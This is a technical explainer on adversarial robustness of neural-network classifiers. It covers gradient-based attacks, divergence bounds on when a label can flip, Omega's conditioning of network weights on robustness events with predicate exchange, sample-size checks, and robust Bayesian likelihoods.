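# Adversarial robustness as a constraint on a classifier's output distribution

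## What it means for an output distribution to be stable

A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as the animal in a photograph or the value of a handwritten digit. A neural-network classifier computes a probability for every label, and its answer is the label with the highest probability. The probabilities for one input make up the output distribution. A classifier is adversarially robust if small, deliberately chosen changes to an input don't change its answer. Robustness can also mean that the output distribution barely changes.

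*The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (Tavares, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the probabilistic programming language Omega, proposed conditioning a network on the requirement that its output distribution be stable, just as one conditions on data. Other researchers have built similar requirements into Bayesian likelihoods, training penalties, explicit training limits, noise mechanisms and verification problems. All of this work uses a few basic definitions and some arithmetic about how far probabilities can move before the label changes.

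### Adversarial examples and two ways to find them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network give a different, chosen label. They succeeded for every sample on every network they studied. With AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1 was enough to change the label of a varied set of photographs to "ostrich". They named the altered images adversarial examples. Networks with a different architecture, or trained on different data, also misclassified many of these images, so the flaw was not specific to one training run. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a more recent theoretical paper, extends the finding, as its title indicates, to most convolutional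 networks, a standard type in image recognition.

A change δ to an input x counts as "small" if it belongs to the perturbation set, the collection of changes an attacker may make. This set usually contains every δ whose norm (size) is at most some number ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ. Either norm is a stand-in for "a person would not notice". Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) concede in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* that this condition is hard to formalise.

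The fast gradient sign method finds a damaging δ in one step. It starts from the loss L, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse for the correct label y. The gradient of L with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the network's weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the method together with an explanation of why something so crude should work. Take a linear model that scores an input by a weighted sum of its n pixels, with weights of average magnitude m. Moving each pixel by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by ε·m·n. The largest change to any pixel stays at ε however many pixels there are, while the shift in the score grows with n.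 For a 784-pixel digit with m = 0.05 and ε = 0.1 the shift is about 3.9, which in a two-label logistic model takes a probability of 0.88 down to 0.13.

For logistic regression, the one-step attack is exactly the worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to distinguish 3s from 7s, and the attack at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Against a deeper network on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the attack produced an error rate of 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. On average, then, these errors had nearly all of the probability on a wrong label, far more than was needed to change the prediction.

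On a deep network a single step is only an approximation, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method's design goal was speed, not optimality. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of size α. After each one it moves the result back to the nearest point of the allowed region, an operation written Π:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

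Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made projected gradient descent the standard test of robustness in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They started the attack from a random point in the perturbation set, and often restarted it from several.

### Three different output distributions

The phrase "output distribution" covers three objects, and a guarantee about one of them need not carry over to another.

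A network with fixed weights converts its raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides each result by their sum. Szegedy and colleagues interpret these probabilities as a conditional distribution of the label given the input. The computation is deterministic, so the same image always gives the same probabilities.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, repeatedly add fresh Gaussian noise to every pixel of an image and record which label the network picks. The output distribution of this noisy classifier is the share of draws that went to each label, which they warn is different from the softmax distribution. If a network gives "cat" a softmax probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy of a photograph, the network picks "cat" on every draw, so the label's frequency is 1.

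A Bayesian neural network has a distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting, and it predicts by averaging the softmax outputs of the networks those weights define. The average is stable if every network in it is stable, but it can also be stable when the individual networks are not. For example, a perturbation might lower the probability of "cat" from 0.9 to 0.1 in one network and raise it from 0.1 to 0.9 in another. If the two networks count equally, their average is 0.5 both before and after the perturbation.

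### Conditioning on an event

Three candidate networks, A, B and C, can stand in for the infinitely many weight settings of a real model. Suppose their prior probabilities, before any data, are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that A gives the observed training labels a probability of 0.2, while B and C each give them 0.4. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood yields 0.10, 0.12 and 0.08. Dividing these by their sum, 0.30, yields posterior probabilities of about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27.

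The statement that no allowed perturbation of a certain image moves the network's output distribution by more than 0.1 is either true or false for given weights. Statements of this type are robustness events. In the definition that Tavares and colleagues use, conditioning on an event means restricting the model to the cases where the event holds and dividing by the event's probability. If the statement is true of B and C but false of A, conditioning removes A and divides the probabilities of B and C, 0.12 and 0.08, by their sum of 0.20, which gives 0.6 and 0.4.

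The odds between B and C are still three to two, since the event does not distinguish between them. But if A, B and C give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the averaged probability falls from 0.74 to 0.66, because A, the most confident network, was the fragile one.

The recipe divides by the probability of the event, so that probability must be above zero. This is a practical reason to allow a change up to some tolerance instead of requiring no change at all, which may well have probability zero in a model with continuous weights.

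### The constraint, and two measures of change

Write p(·|x) for the whole output distribution at input x. The stability constraint is

D(p(·|x), p(·|x+δ)) ≤ τ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ε limits the change to the input, τ limits the change to the output, and D is some measure of how far apart two distributions are. Pinot and colleagues define robustness for randomised classifiers in this form, with different letters, and require it to hold at every possible input.

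Requiring stability at every possible input is a strong demand. A classifier that outputs bare labels puts probability 1 on a single label, so any two of its outputs are either identical or as far apart as distributions can be. If neighbouring inputs must always get the same label, and small steps connect any input to any other, all inputs must share one label. Probabilities that shift gradually avoid this, but only if inputs confidently given different labels are far enough apart. If each step of length ε may move at most a tenth of the probability, it takes at least ten steps to get from an input classified as "cat" with certainty to one classified as "dog" with certainty. Imposing the constraint only at the training inputs avoids the difficulty but doesn't guarantee stability anywhere else.

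Total variation is the simpler of the two common choices for D. For distributions P and Q with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the amount of probability that has to move to turn P into Q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

KL divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and has no upper limit. It is not symmetric. If the old distribution is (0.9, 0.1) and the new one is (0.5, 0.5), then KL(old‖new) is 0.37 and KL(new‖old) is 0.51. Papers differ on which order they use. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) measures instability by the largest KL(old‖new) within the ε-ball, so a tolerance from that paper is not interchangeable with a tolerance on KL(new‖old).

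Pinsker's inequality links the two measures. In the form that *Dynamics and Inference for Voter Model Processes* (2022) gives,

KL(P‖Q) ≥ 2·TV(P, Q)²,

so a limit of τ on the KL divergence, in either order, keeps total variation below or at √(τ/2). A limit on total variation gives no such control over KL. Lowering one label's probability from 0.01 to 0 costs at most a hundredth in total variation if that probability goes to the other labels, yet it makes KL(old‖new) infinite.

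### When stability fixes the label

Let p₁ and p₂ be the largest and second-largest probabilities at the original input. The predicted label can change only if another label's probability reaches that of the original top label. These two probabilities initially differ by at least p₁ − p₂, and moving an amount t of probability from the top label to the other reduces the difference by 2t. So the predicted label cannot change while the total variation distance from the original distribution stays below (p₁ − p₂)/2.

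The threshold for KL(new‖old) takes a little more work. Consider the new distribution M that produces a tie between the top two labels as cheaply as possible. It gives each of them √(p₁p₂)/Z and every other label pᵢ/Z, where Z makes the total come to 1:

Z = 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2√(p₁p₂).

For any new distribution Q, expanding the logarithms gives

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖M) − ln Z + ½(q₂ − q₁)·ln(p₁/p₂).

If the runner-up has caught up, then q₂ ≥ q₁ and the last term is not negative. KL(Q‖M) is never negative either. What remains is

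KL(new‖old) ≥ −ln(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2√(p₁p₂)).

A label further down the ranking needs an even larger KL divergence to overtake the top label, so the bound holds for any change of label, and M shows that no better bound is possible. Li and colleagues prove a more general version for the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence as a limiting case. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) derives the same KL threshold using convex duality and writes it as −ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²).

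If p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the total-variation threshold is 0.4. For KL(new‖old), √(p₁p₂) is 0.3 and Z is 0.6, so the threshold is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. For KL(old‖new), the closest tied distribution gives both labels the average of p₁ and p₂, and the threshold is about 0.37. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the total-variation threshold alone gives 0.32, which is safe in both orders but stricter than necessary.

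| Top two probabilities | Total variation | KL(new‖old) | KL(old‖new) | KL limit from Pinsker alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.511 | 0.368 | 0.320 |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.053 | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |

The thresholds for a label change fall sharply as the top two probabilities get closer. A tolerance of 0.1 in KL(new‖old) protects the label on the confident input by a wide margin but does not protect it on the other two. A single τ for a whole dataset therefore guarantees the label on some inputs and not on others. The label can also stay the same when the constraint is violated. For example, a move from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) shifts 0.4 of the probability without changing the label.

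Pinot and colleagues prove that if a classifier draws its answer at random from its output distribution, and an attack can shift that distribution by at most τ in total variation, then the attack raises the error by at most τ, regardless of margins. With 15% error on clean inputs and τ = 0.1, the error under attack is at most 25%. This bound does not hold for a classifier that always gives the top label, because a tiny shift near a tie can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

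### Stable is not the same as right

The stability constraint does not depend on the true label, so a classifier can satisfy it without being accurate. A classifier that gives the same output distribution for every input satisfies it with τ = 0, whatever D and ε are. Pinot and colleagues give the example of a classifier that always outputs uniform probabilities, which is very robust but completely inaccurate.

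Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong with no attack. Boundary error, the only part that depends on stability, is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes.

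In their illustration, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips perfectly has a natural error of 0, but its error under attack is 100% because every input is within ε of a border. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an error of 50% with or without an attack, so it is better if judged by error under attack alone. The example is somewhat artificial, because the allowed perturbations are large enough to change the *true* label, which a sensible choice of ε should rule out.

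This collapse does happen in practice. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against projected gradient descent, the networks learned to predict one fixed class, even though they could become accurate classifiers with ordinary training. Larger networks did not have this problem.

A classifier that is not constant can still be stably wrong. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, observe that if a model is confidently wrong at some input, a proof of stability guarantees only that it stays wrong nearby. No method can remove all of the error, because some inputs do not determine their label. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) proves that the best achievable robustness cannot exceed the best achievable accuracy. With ten classes, if the ideal classifier errs on 4.5% of inputs, at least 5% must fail a test of robust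 accuracy. Stability is therefore worth reporting only alongside accuracy, or in a measure that combines the two.

### Tested by attack, or proved

The usual measure combining accuracy and stability is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly both unperturbed and under every perturbation in the set. Nobody can compute this share directly for a large network, so researchers compute upper and lower bounds on it.

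Attack-tested robustness is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under the attacks someone has tried. It is an upper bound on true robustness, because a better attack might succeed where those failed. Mądry and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, show how much the choice of attack matters. Their robustly trained network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. With changes of up to 8 per pixel on the 0–255 scale, the same network's accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% under twenty.

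They did have grounds for thinking the strongest attack was close to the limit. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The clustering is decent evidence about gradient attacks, but they acknowledge that isolated worse points could exist, and the conjecture does not cover other types of attack.

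Certified robustness is the share of test inputs for which someone has *proved* that the correct label holds for every δ in the perturbation set. It can underestimate robustness but not overestimate it, since an input without a proof may still be robust. Complete verification, which settles every case, is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU unit, as Brau and colleagues recount. Practical methods therefore use conservative bounds that take less computation but fail to certify some robust inputs. Even a network that is hard to fool may have no usable proof of robustness.

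True robustness lies between the two figures, which are often far apart. Li and colleagues measured both for their noisy classifier and found a noticeable gap. They suggested that their bound may be loose, or that stronger attacks may exist that nobody has yet developed.

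## Conditioning a network's weights on being robust

In *Omega*, a talk at a conference on the Julia programming language, Tavares (2018) argued that a programmer should be able to "simply assert" that a classifier withstands adversarial attack. Tavares and colleagues developed the idea the following year. The programmer specifies a distribution over a network's weights, states the robustness requirement as a condition, and uses an inference algorithm to find weights that meet it, without having to design a special loss function or training procedure. The obstacle is that the requirement concerns a probability, which a model cannot condition on.

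### A probability is a number, not an event

Conditioning needs an event, and the probability that a label survives an attack is not one. Take three networks A, B and C again, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and suppose that an attack leaves the label unchanged on 90% of inputs for A, 99.5% for B and 100% for C. If the network and the input are both random,

P(label unchanged) = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.995 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.9485.

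This average is the same whichever network is drawn. The requirement that it exceed 0.99 is therefore false for every network, and conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero. Had the average been 0.995, the requirement would always have been met, so conditioning on it would have changed nothing. In a programming language the mistake is a type error, because the conditioning operator requires a true-or-false random variable and is given a constant.

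Tavares and colleagues explain their way out with rainfall. A model gives one figure for expected rainfall, but the figure rises for someone who sees clouds and falls to zero for someone who sees none. Before anyone looks at the sky, the revised expectation is itself uncertain, and the model determines how likely each value is. Their random conditional distribution, written X‖Θ, captures this kind of uncertainty for any two random variables X and Θ:

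(X‖Θ)(ω) = X | Θ = Θ(ω),

where ω is one complete outcome of all the randomness in the model. In words: draw a value of Θ, hold it fixed, and return the distribution that X has given that value. A probability computed from X‖Θ depends on which Θ came up, so it is a random variable. For expectations this is just the conditional expectation of ordinary probability theory, as Tavares and colleagues prove. But the same construction covers variance, entropy and KL divergence, so in principle a programmer could write the stability constraint itself in Omega.

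Let Θ be the weights of one of the three networks, A, B or C. P(label unchanged ‖ Θ) equals 0.90 with probability 0.5, 0.995 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.2. The robustness event is that this value exceeds 0.99, which is true for B and C but false for A, so conditioning on it removes A.

Probabilities of probabilities have long been controversial, partly because no experiment seems able to check them. Tavares and colleagues follow Judea Pearl, who showed in the 1980s that a causal model contains what is needed to compute them. The distributions of weights and inputs determine how robust the network is likely to be, so nobody has to supply a separate opinion about it.

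Older probabilistic languages can achieve the same effect by running one inference problem inside another. Tavares and colleagues compared Omega with one of them, WebPPL, on variants of three small models. Asking a new question about a distributional property took one edit in Omega and many in WebPPL. This makes Omega more convenient, but it doesn't make the computation any easier.

### Which variables to hold fixed

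What conditioning removes depends on which variables Θ contains. Tavares and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring classifier that should offer jobs to qualified members of two groups at similar rates. If Θ contains only the classifier's weights, conditioning on fairness removes unfair classifiers, but if Θ also contains the candidates, conditioning would "in effect eliminate portions of the population".

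The same mistake would ruin a robustness condition. The fast gradient sign method always produces the same perturbation from the same weights and input, so once both are fixed, the probability that the label is unchanged is either 1 or 0. Requiring it to exceed 0.99 then only requires this network to keep its label on this input. Conditioning on that removes the combinations of weights and input where the label changes, which for network A are a tenth of its inputs. A's probability hardly moves, from 0.5 to 0.45/0.9485, or about 0.47. Every label in the conditioned model survives the attack, although no network has become more robust.

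### The robustness program

The case study concerns a small neural network that uses a person's gender, age, education and capital gains to predict whether they have a high income. It has three layers and two hidden neurons. Tavares and colleagues took it from the benchmarks of FairSquare, a tool for verifying fairness. The largest neural network in those benchmarks has 37 parameters, according to *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019).

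The Omega program begins with a population model, a small probabilistic program that generates random people with plausible combinations of features. For the prior, it replaces each trained weight with a normal distribution centred on the trained value, with a standard deviation of 1. Centring the distributions this way is meant to keep the sampled networks similar to the original. The training data influence the program only through these trained values. Unlike methods that build robustness into a Bayesian likelihood, the program never conditions on the training labels.

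For each draw of weights and each generated person, the program computes a fast-gradient perturbation and adds it to the four features. If the program instead reused a perturbation computed for the original network, the attack might well fail against a network with different weights, and the condition would then favour networks for differing from the original rather than for being robust.

The program next compares the predicted label before and after the attack. Its robustness event is

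P(label after attack = label before attack ‖ weights) > 0.99.

Omega approximates the probability on the left by averaging over sampled people. The last two steps condition the weights on the event and sample from the resulting distribution. Each sample is a separate network with its own output distribution. Unlike a Bayesian neural network, the program doesn't average the networks' predictions.

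Tavares and colleagues chose 0.99 instead of 1 because, with continuous inputs, some people will always lie very close to the boundary between the two labels. The drawback is that the event allows up to 1% of the population to be vulnerable, no matter who they are.

### Finding weights that satisfy the event

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to condition. It draws weights from the prior and keeps them if the event is true. Otherwise, it tries again. If the check is exact, the accepted weights are exact samples from the conditional distribution. The expected number of attempts per accepted network is one divided by the probability of the event. For A, B and C, that is two attempts on average. If only one weight setting in 10,000 were robust, and each check involved attacking 1,000 inputs, accepting a single network would take about ten million attacks.

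A failed attempt also gives the search almost no guidance, because "false" doesn't show whether the network narrowly missed the threshold or fell far short. Most Bayesian software avoids this problem with a likelihood, a formula for how well given weights fit the observations, but the probability in this event has no tractable formula.

Omega therefore uses a method that Tavares, Burroni and colleagues (2019), in *Predicate Exchange*, describe in full. A predicate is a true-or-false condition, and the first part of the method replaces it with a soft version that takes values between 0 and 1. The soft predicate equals 1 exactly when the original condition is true. Otherwise its value depends on the distance r to satisfying the condition and on a temperature α:

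exp(−r²/α).

Ideally, r would be the distance the weights must move before the network becomes robust. No general procedure can compute that distance, so the method softens each comparison in the program separately. For "rate > 0.99", r is how far the rate falls below 0.99. Multiplying the soft predicate by the prior density gives an approximate posterior, which makes fragile networks less probable instead of excluding them.

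High temperatures make the soft predicate almost flat, and the sampler can wander widely through the space of weights. At low temperatures it is close to the true condition, but the sampler easily gets stuck. In their own experiments, Tavares, Burroni and colleagues ran four chains, each a sequence of small random changes to the variables, at temperatures spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 100,000 down to 0.00001. For a threshold of 0.99, those temperatures give the following soft values:

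| Share of labels unchanged | α = 100,000 | α ≈ 46 | α ≈ 0.022 | α = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.985 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | about 0 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | about 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00001 | about 0 |

Only the coldest chain distinguishes sharply between the original network's 0.97 and the required 0.99. The hotter chains find promising regions and pass them to the colder ones.

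This passing down is replica exchange, the second part of the method. Every ten iterations, the algorithm proposes that chains at neighbouring temperatures swap their current states. If the chains have soft predicates s₁ and s₂ and are at weights x and y, the prior cancels out and the swap goes ahead with probability min(1, A), where

A = s₁(y)·s₂(x) / (s₁(x)·s₂(y)).

Suppose the coldest chain holds a network with a rate of 0.985 and its neighbour holds one with a rate of 0.995. A is then about 12, so the swap is certain. The reverse swap, which would move the better network out of the coldest chain, has a probability of about 0.08.

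Finally, the algorithm discards every state that violates the original condition and keeps the rest, whichever chain they came from. It can pool them because all the soft predicates equal 1 wherever the condition holds, so every chain has the same target distribution on that set. If the chains converge, the remaining draws come from the exact posterior. If the condition has probability zero, no states remain, so the method has to stop at a temperature above zero, which gives only an approximation.

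Tavares, Burroni and colleagues tested predicate exchange on a problem with a known answer, sampling normal variables conditioned on lying in a thin ring around the origin. In one dimension the ring consists of two short intervals, one just beyond +1 and one just beyond −1. When each interval is 0.1 wide, about one prior draw in 22 lands in them, and rejection sampling works well. When each is 0.00001 wide, only about one in 200,000 does, and rejection sampling timed out. It also timed out on both 100-dimensional problems, whereas predicate exchange returned samples every time.

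However, the samples that predicate exchange returns can be unevenly distributed. By symmetry, the average in each problem should be zero. For the very thin one-dimensional ring, predicate exchange gave an average of 0.47, so roughly three quarters of its samples were on the positive side. Two competing methods were off by about half as much. Applied to a neural network, a sampler with this weakness could return many variations on one type of robust network and too few of other types that should be equally probable.

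*Soft Constraints for Inference with Declarative Knowledge* (Tavares, Burroni and colleagues, 2018), the preprint of the same work, notes that the method also can't detect a condition that is impossible to satisfy, and leaves it to the user to rule this out. A robustness requirement that no network in the prior meets would be such a condition. The sampler would never finish, and the user would have no indication of whether the requirement is impossible or merely hard to meet.

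### Ten sampled networks

Before conditioning, attacks left the income classifier's label unchanged on 97% of 1,000 random inputs. Tavares and colleagues then drew ten networks from the conditioned distribution and attacked each on 1,000 inputs. The share of inputs whose label didn't change ranged from 96.6% to 100% across the networks and averaged 98.8%. Drawing all ten networks took 86 seconds on a laptop.

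On average, the attack changed 1.2% of labels, down from 3%, which is too large a drop to attribute to chance in the test inputs. But the average share left unchanged, 98.8%, is still below the 99% that the program required, so at least one of the ten networks failed to meet the requirement. The worst network kept 96.6% of its labels, which is no better than the original.

A network with a true rate of 0.99 would score 96.6% or less on 1,000 inputs only about twice in a billion attempts, so the sampler must have returned a network that violates the condition, which exact conditioning never does. Tavares and colleagues name two possible causes, the approximations in estimating the probability and in the solver, and acknowledge that their approach does not guarantee that the specification is met.

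If the program had checked each candidate on 1,000 people, a network with a true rate of 0.966 would have passed less than once in a million checks. With only 100 people, it would have passed about 3% of the time. So either the program estimated the probability from far fewer samples than the final test used, or the solver kept states that satisfied only the soft condition. The paper doesn't give the number of samples, so we can't tell which.

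The companion experiment on fairness has stronger support. The program sampled ten fair versions of another income classifier in 30 seconds, and FairSquare verified that all ten were fair. The robust networks were checked only against the same attack that was used to condition them.

Tavares and colleagues use the case study to demonstrate the expressiveness of the language. It does this well enough, since the whole requirement takes only a few lines of code. They do not claim to have solved the problem of adversarial inputs, and they do not aim to compete with existing techniques, given the limitations of their solvers. They claim an advantage over other methods only where the user has prior knowledge of the input distribution.

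### How the experiment differs from the proposal

In their introduction, Tavares and colleagues propose conditioning on the property that small random perturbations cannot dramatically change the classification distribution. The experiment replaces the random perturbations with one deliberate attack, and the classification distribution with the predicted label.

The condition is harder to meet when the perturbations come from an attack than when they are random. In the linear model from the discussion of the fast gradient sign method, the worst perturbation shifts the score by ε·m·n. If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical total is about ε·m·√n when the weights have equal magnitude. For a 784-pixel digit with m = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the worst shift is 3.9 and the typical random shift is 0.14. An image classifier could therefore easily meet the condition in the introduction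 and still have no resistance to a deliberate attack. The income classifier has only four inputs, so the two shifts differ by a factor of only about two, and the study shows little about how much the two conditions would differ on images.

Using the label makes the condition weaker, because the output distribution can shift a lot without changing the label. The experiment conditions on label stability under one attack and provides no evidence about the stability of output distributions. The definition of X‖Θ does allow a programmer to condition on this stability.

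Conditioning on a single attack is also risky, because the sampler may find weights that defeat the attack without making the network robust. If the hidden neurons are ReLUs, which output zero for every negative input, the attack's gradient is zero for any person for whom both neurons output zero. The fast gradient sign method then adds nothing to the features, and the program records an unchanged label, although a larger step in some direction might still change it. Tavares and colleagues list "obfuscating gradients" among the techniques for improving robustness, but the paper they cite for it, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, is titled *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Testing the ten networks with projected gradient descent from random starting points would have helped guard against this problem with little computation. With only four features, even a dense grid search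 around each person might have been feasible.

The figures are hard to interpret because the paper does not report the sampled networks' clean accuracy (the share of people they classify correctly without an attack) or the size of the trained weights. A network that always predicts "low income" always passes the test, so the 100% at the top of the range could come from a useless classifier as easily as from an excellent one. The prior does not exclude such networks. Its standard deviation of 1 on every weight could be a slight disturbance or a drastic one, depending on the size of the trained weights. Some of the improvement from 97% to 98.8% may have come from networks that predict one label for nearly everyone.

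A direct remedy in Omega is to add a minimum accuracy on labelled data to the condition. The combined condition would be easy to write, because the soft version of "and" takes the smaller of two soft values. Sampling would probably be harder, since the event would be rarer. Tavares, Burroni and colleagues also found that two softened conditions on different scales can influence the sampler unequally, and they had to add weights to balance them.

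The paper also omits the perturbation size, ε. Nearly any classifier keeps 97% of its labels if ε is small enough, and very few do if it is large enough. The units matter too, because the fast gradient sign method moves every feature by the same amount. If the features haven't been rescaled, a step of 1 is a year of age but only a dollar of capital gains. Without ε and the scaling, readers can't compare 98.8% with a result from another method or judge whether the perturbed person is still realistic. It is also not obvious what a small perturbation of gender would mean.

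### How many samples a robustness check takes

Even with a better sampler, the program would have to estimate a probability from a finite number of people. Suppose it checks each candidate on 1,000 people and accepts a network if more than 99% keep their labels, so that at most nine labels may change. A network with a true rate of 98.5% will have 15 changed labels on average, but about 6.8% of the time it will have nine or fewer and pass. A network with a true rate of exactly 99% will pass slightly less than half of the time. If a score of exactly 99% also counted, the 98.5% network would pass 11.7% of the time.

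An error rate of 6.8% matters more for a sampler, which checks many candidates and keeps those that pass, than for a single check. If networks with a true rate of 0.985 are ten times as common under the prior as those with 0.995, an average of 0.68 out of every ten weaker networks pass, while the one stronger network passes about 97% of the time. About 41% of the accepted networks are then below the threshold, even though the test is right about each type more than nine times in ten. When robust networks are rare, the search is therefore slower and its results are less trustworthy.

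Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe number of samples without any assumption about the true rate. The probability that an average of n independent true-or-false results exceeds its true value by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Keeping this below η requires

n ≥ ln(1/η) / (2t²).

With t = 0.005 (the gap between 0.985 and 0.99) and η = 0.05, the inequality requires about 60,000 people for each candidate network. This number is conservative because proportions close to 1 vary much less than proportions near one half. A normal approximation that uses the actual variance at 0.985 gives only about 1,600. In both calculations, halving t quadruples the number of samples, so ruling out a true rate just below the threshold always takes many samples.

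Later in 2019, Bastani and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Omega paper, built VeriFair, a tool for this kind of check. It keeps drawing samples until the chance of a wrong verdict is below a level that the user sets. The usual inequalities hold only for a number of samples fixed in advance, so VeriFair uses adaptive versions that remain valid when the algorithm determines its own stopping point. With a permitted error probability of one in ten billion, it took 697 seconds to verify a fairness property of a network with about 16 million parameters. VeriFair only needs to run the classifier on chosen inputs and doesn't need access to its internal workings.

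Bastani and colleagues designed VeriFair for fairness, but its specifications compare averages of true-or-false variables with constants, and the robustness event in Omega has that form. However, VeriFair may never stop if a property "just barely holds", because no finite sample can separate a rate of exactly 0.99 from one slightly below. Conditioning on a rare event tends to produce these borderline cases, since networks that narrowly meet the threshold will usually be more common than those that far exceed it. Separating a true rate of 0.991 from 0.99 takes about 1.5 million samples by Hoeffding's inequality at the 5% level, which would be feasible for the ten networks that come out of the sampler but probably not for every candidate inside it.

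More samples would determine only whether the network satisfies the conditioning event as stated. With unlimited people and a perfect sampler, every accepted network would keep more than 99% of its labels on this population under this attack. That guarantee would not cover a different population or a stronger attack.

### Later work on Omega

*A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares, Koppel and colleagues, 2021) introduced the next major version of the language, OmegaC, which adds an operator for asking what would have happened if some variable had been different. One example infers from a frame of video whether a car would still have hit a pedestrian if it had been driving at the speed limit. Others concern blood glucose, migration between islands and whether one object hides another. None concerns the robustness of a classifier, and the core calculus has no ‖ operator.

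OmegaC still uses predicate exchange for inference, and its glucose model uses a prior similar to the earlier work's, with normally distributed noise on the weights of a trained neural network. But OmegaC did not add a larger network, a stronger attack or a measurement of clean accuracy to the 2019 robustness experiment.

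## Building robustness into the likelihood of a Bayesian neural network

Unlike the Omega program, ordinary Bayesian training uses the training labels, through the likelihood. In *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021) built the robustness requirement into the likelihood by replacing the probability of the true label at each training image with one that also depends on the worst nearby image. They kept the rest of Bayes' theorem.

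### The robust likelihood

For fixed weights w, let p(y|x, w) be the softmax probability of the true label y at a training image x. An attacker who may change the image by at most ε can lower this probability to

p_min(ε) = min p(y|x+δ, w) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The robust likelihood treats ε as random and averages p_min(ε) over its distribution. In the version that Wicker and colleagues used for their main experiments, ε is zero with probability λ and has one fixed positive value otherwise, so

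robust likelihood = λ·p(y|x, w) + (1 − λ)·p_min(ε).

The posterior is proportional to the prior times the product of these terms over all training images. Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary likelihood. The paper uses λ = 0.25, so the worst case counts three times as much as the clean image.

This requires more than the stability constraint because both terms involve the true label. A ten-class network that gives uniform probabilities for every image is perfectly stable, but its robust likelihood is only 0.1 per image.

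Suppose a fragile network gives the true label a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.2 at the worst nearby point, while a steadier one gives 0.7 and 0.6. The ordinary likelihood favours the fragile network by 9 to 7. With λ = 0.25, the robust likelihood is 0.375 for the fragile network and 0.625 for the steadier one, which favours the steadier network by 5 to 3. After ten such images, the odds are about 165 to 1. The fragile network still keeps a small share of the posterior, whereas conditioning on a robustness event would have removed it.

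The clean term also limits the effect of any one image. If a network gives the true label a probability of 1 on a clean image, its robust likelihood for that image is at least 0.25, even if it fails completely under attack. One fragile image can therefore reduce the network's posterior weight by at most a factor of four, though thousands of such images will still make that weight negligible.

### Interval bound propagation

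As with complete verification, finding p_min(ε) exactly is impractical for large networks, so Wicker and colleagues compute a lower bound on it with interval bound propagation, which pushes a box of possible inputs through the network layer by layer. For every neuron, the method tracks the centre μ and the half-width r of an interval that is certain to contain its value. A layer with weight matrix W and bias b turns these into

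μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The half-widths add up because every input might lie at whichever end of its interval shifts the sum furthest. The method then applies the activation function to both ends of each interval, which is valid for any function that never decreases, such as the ReLU.

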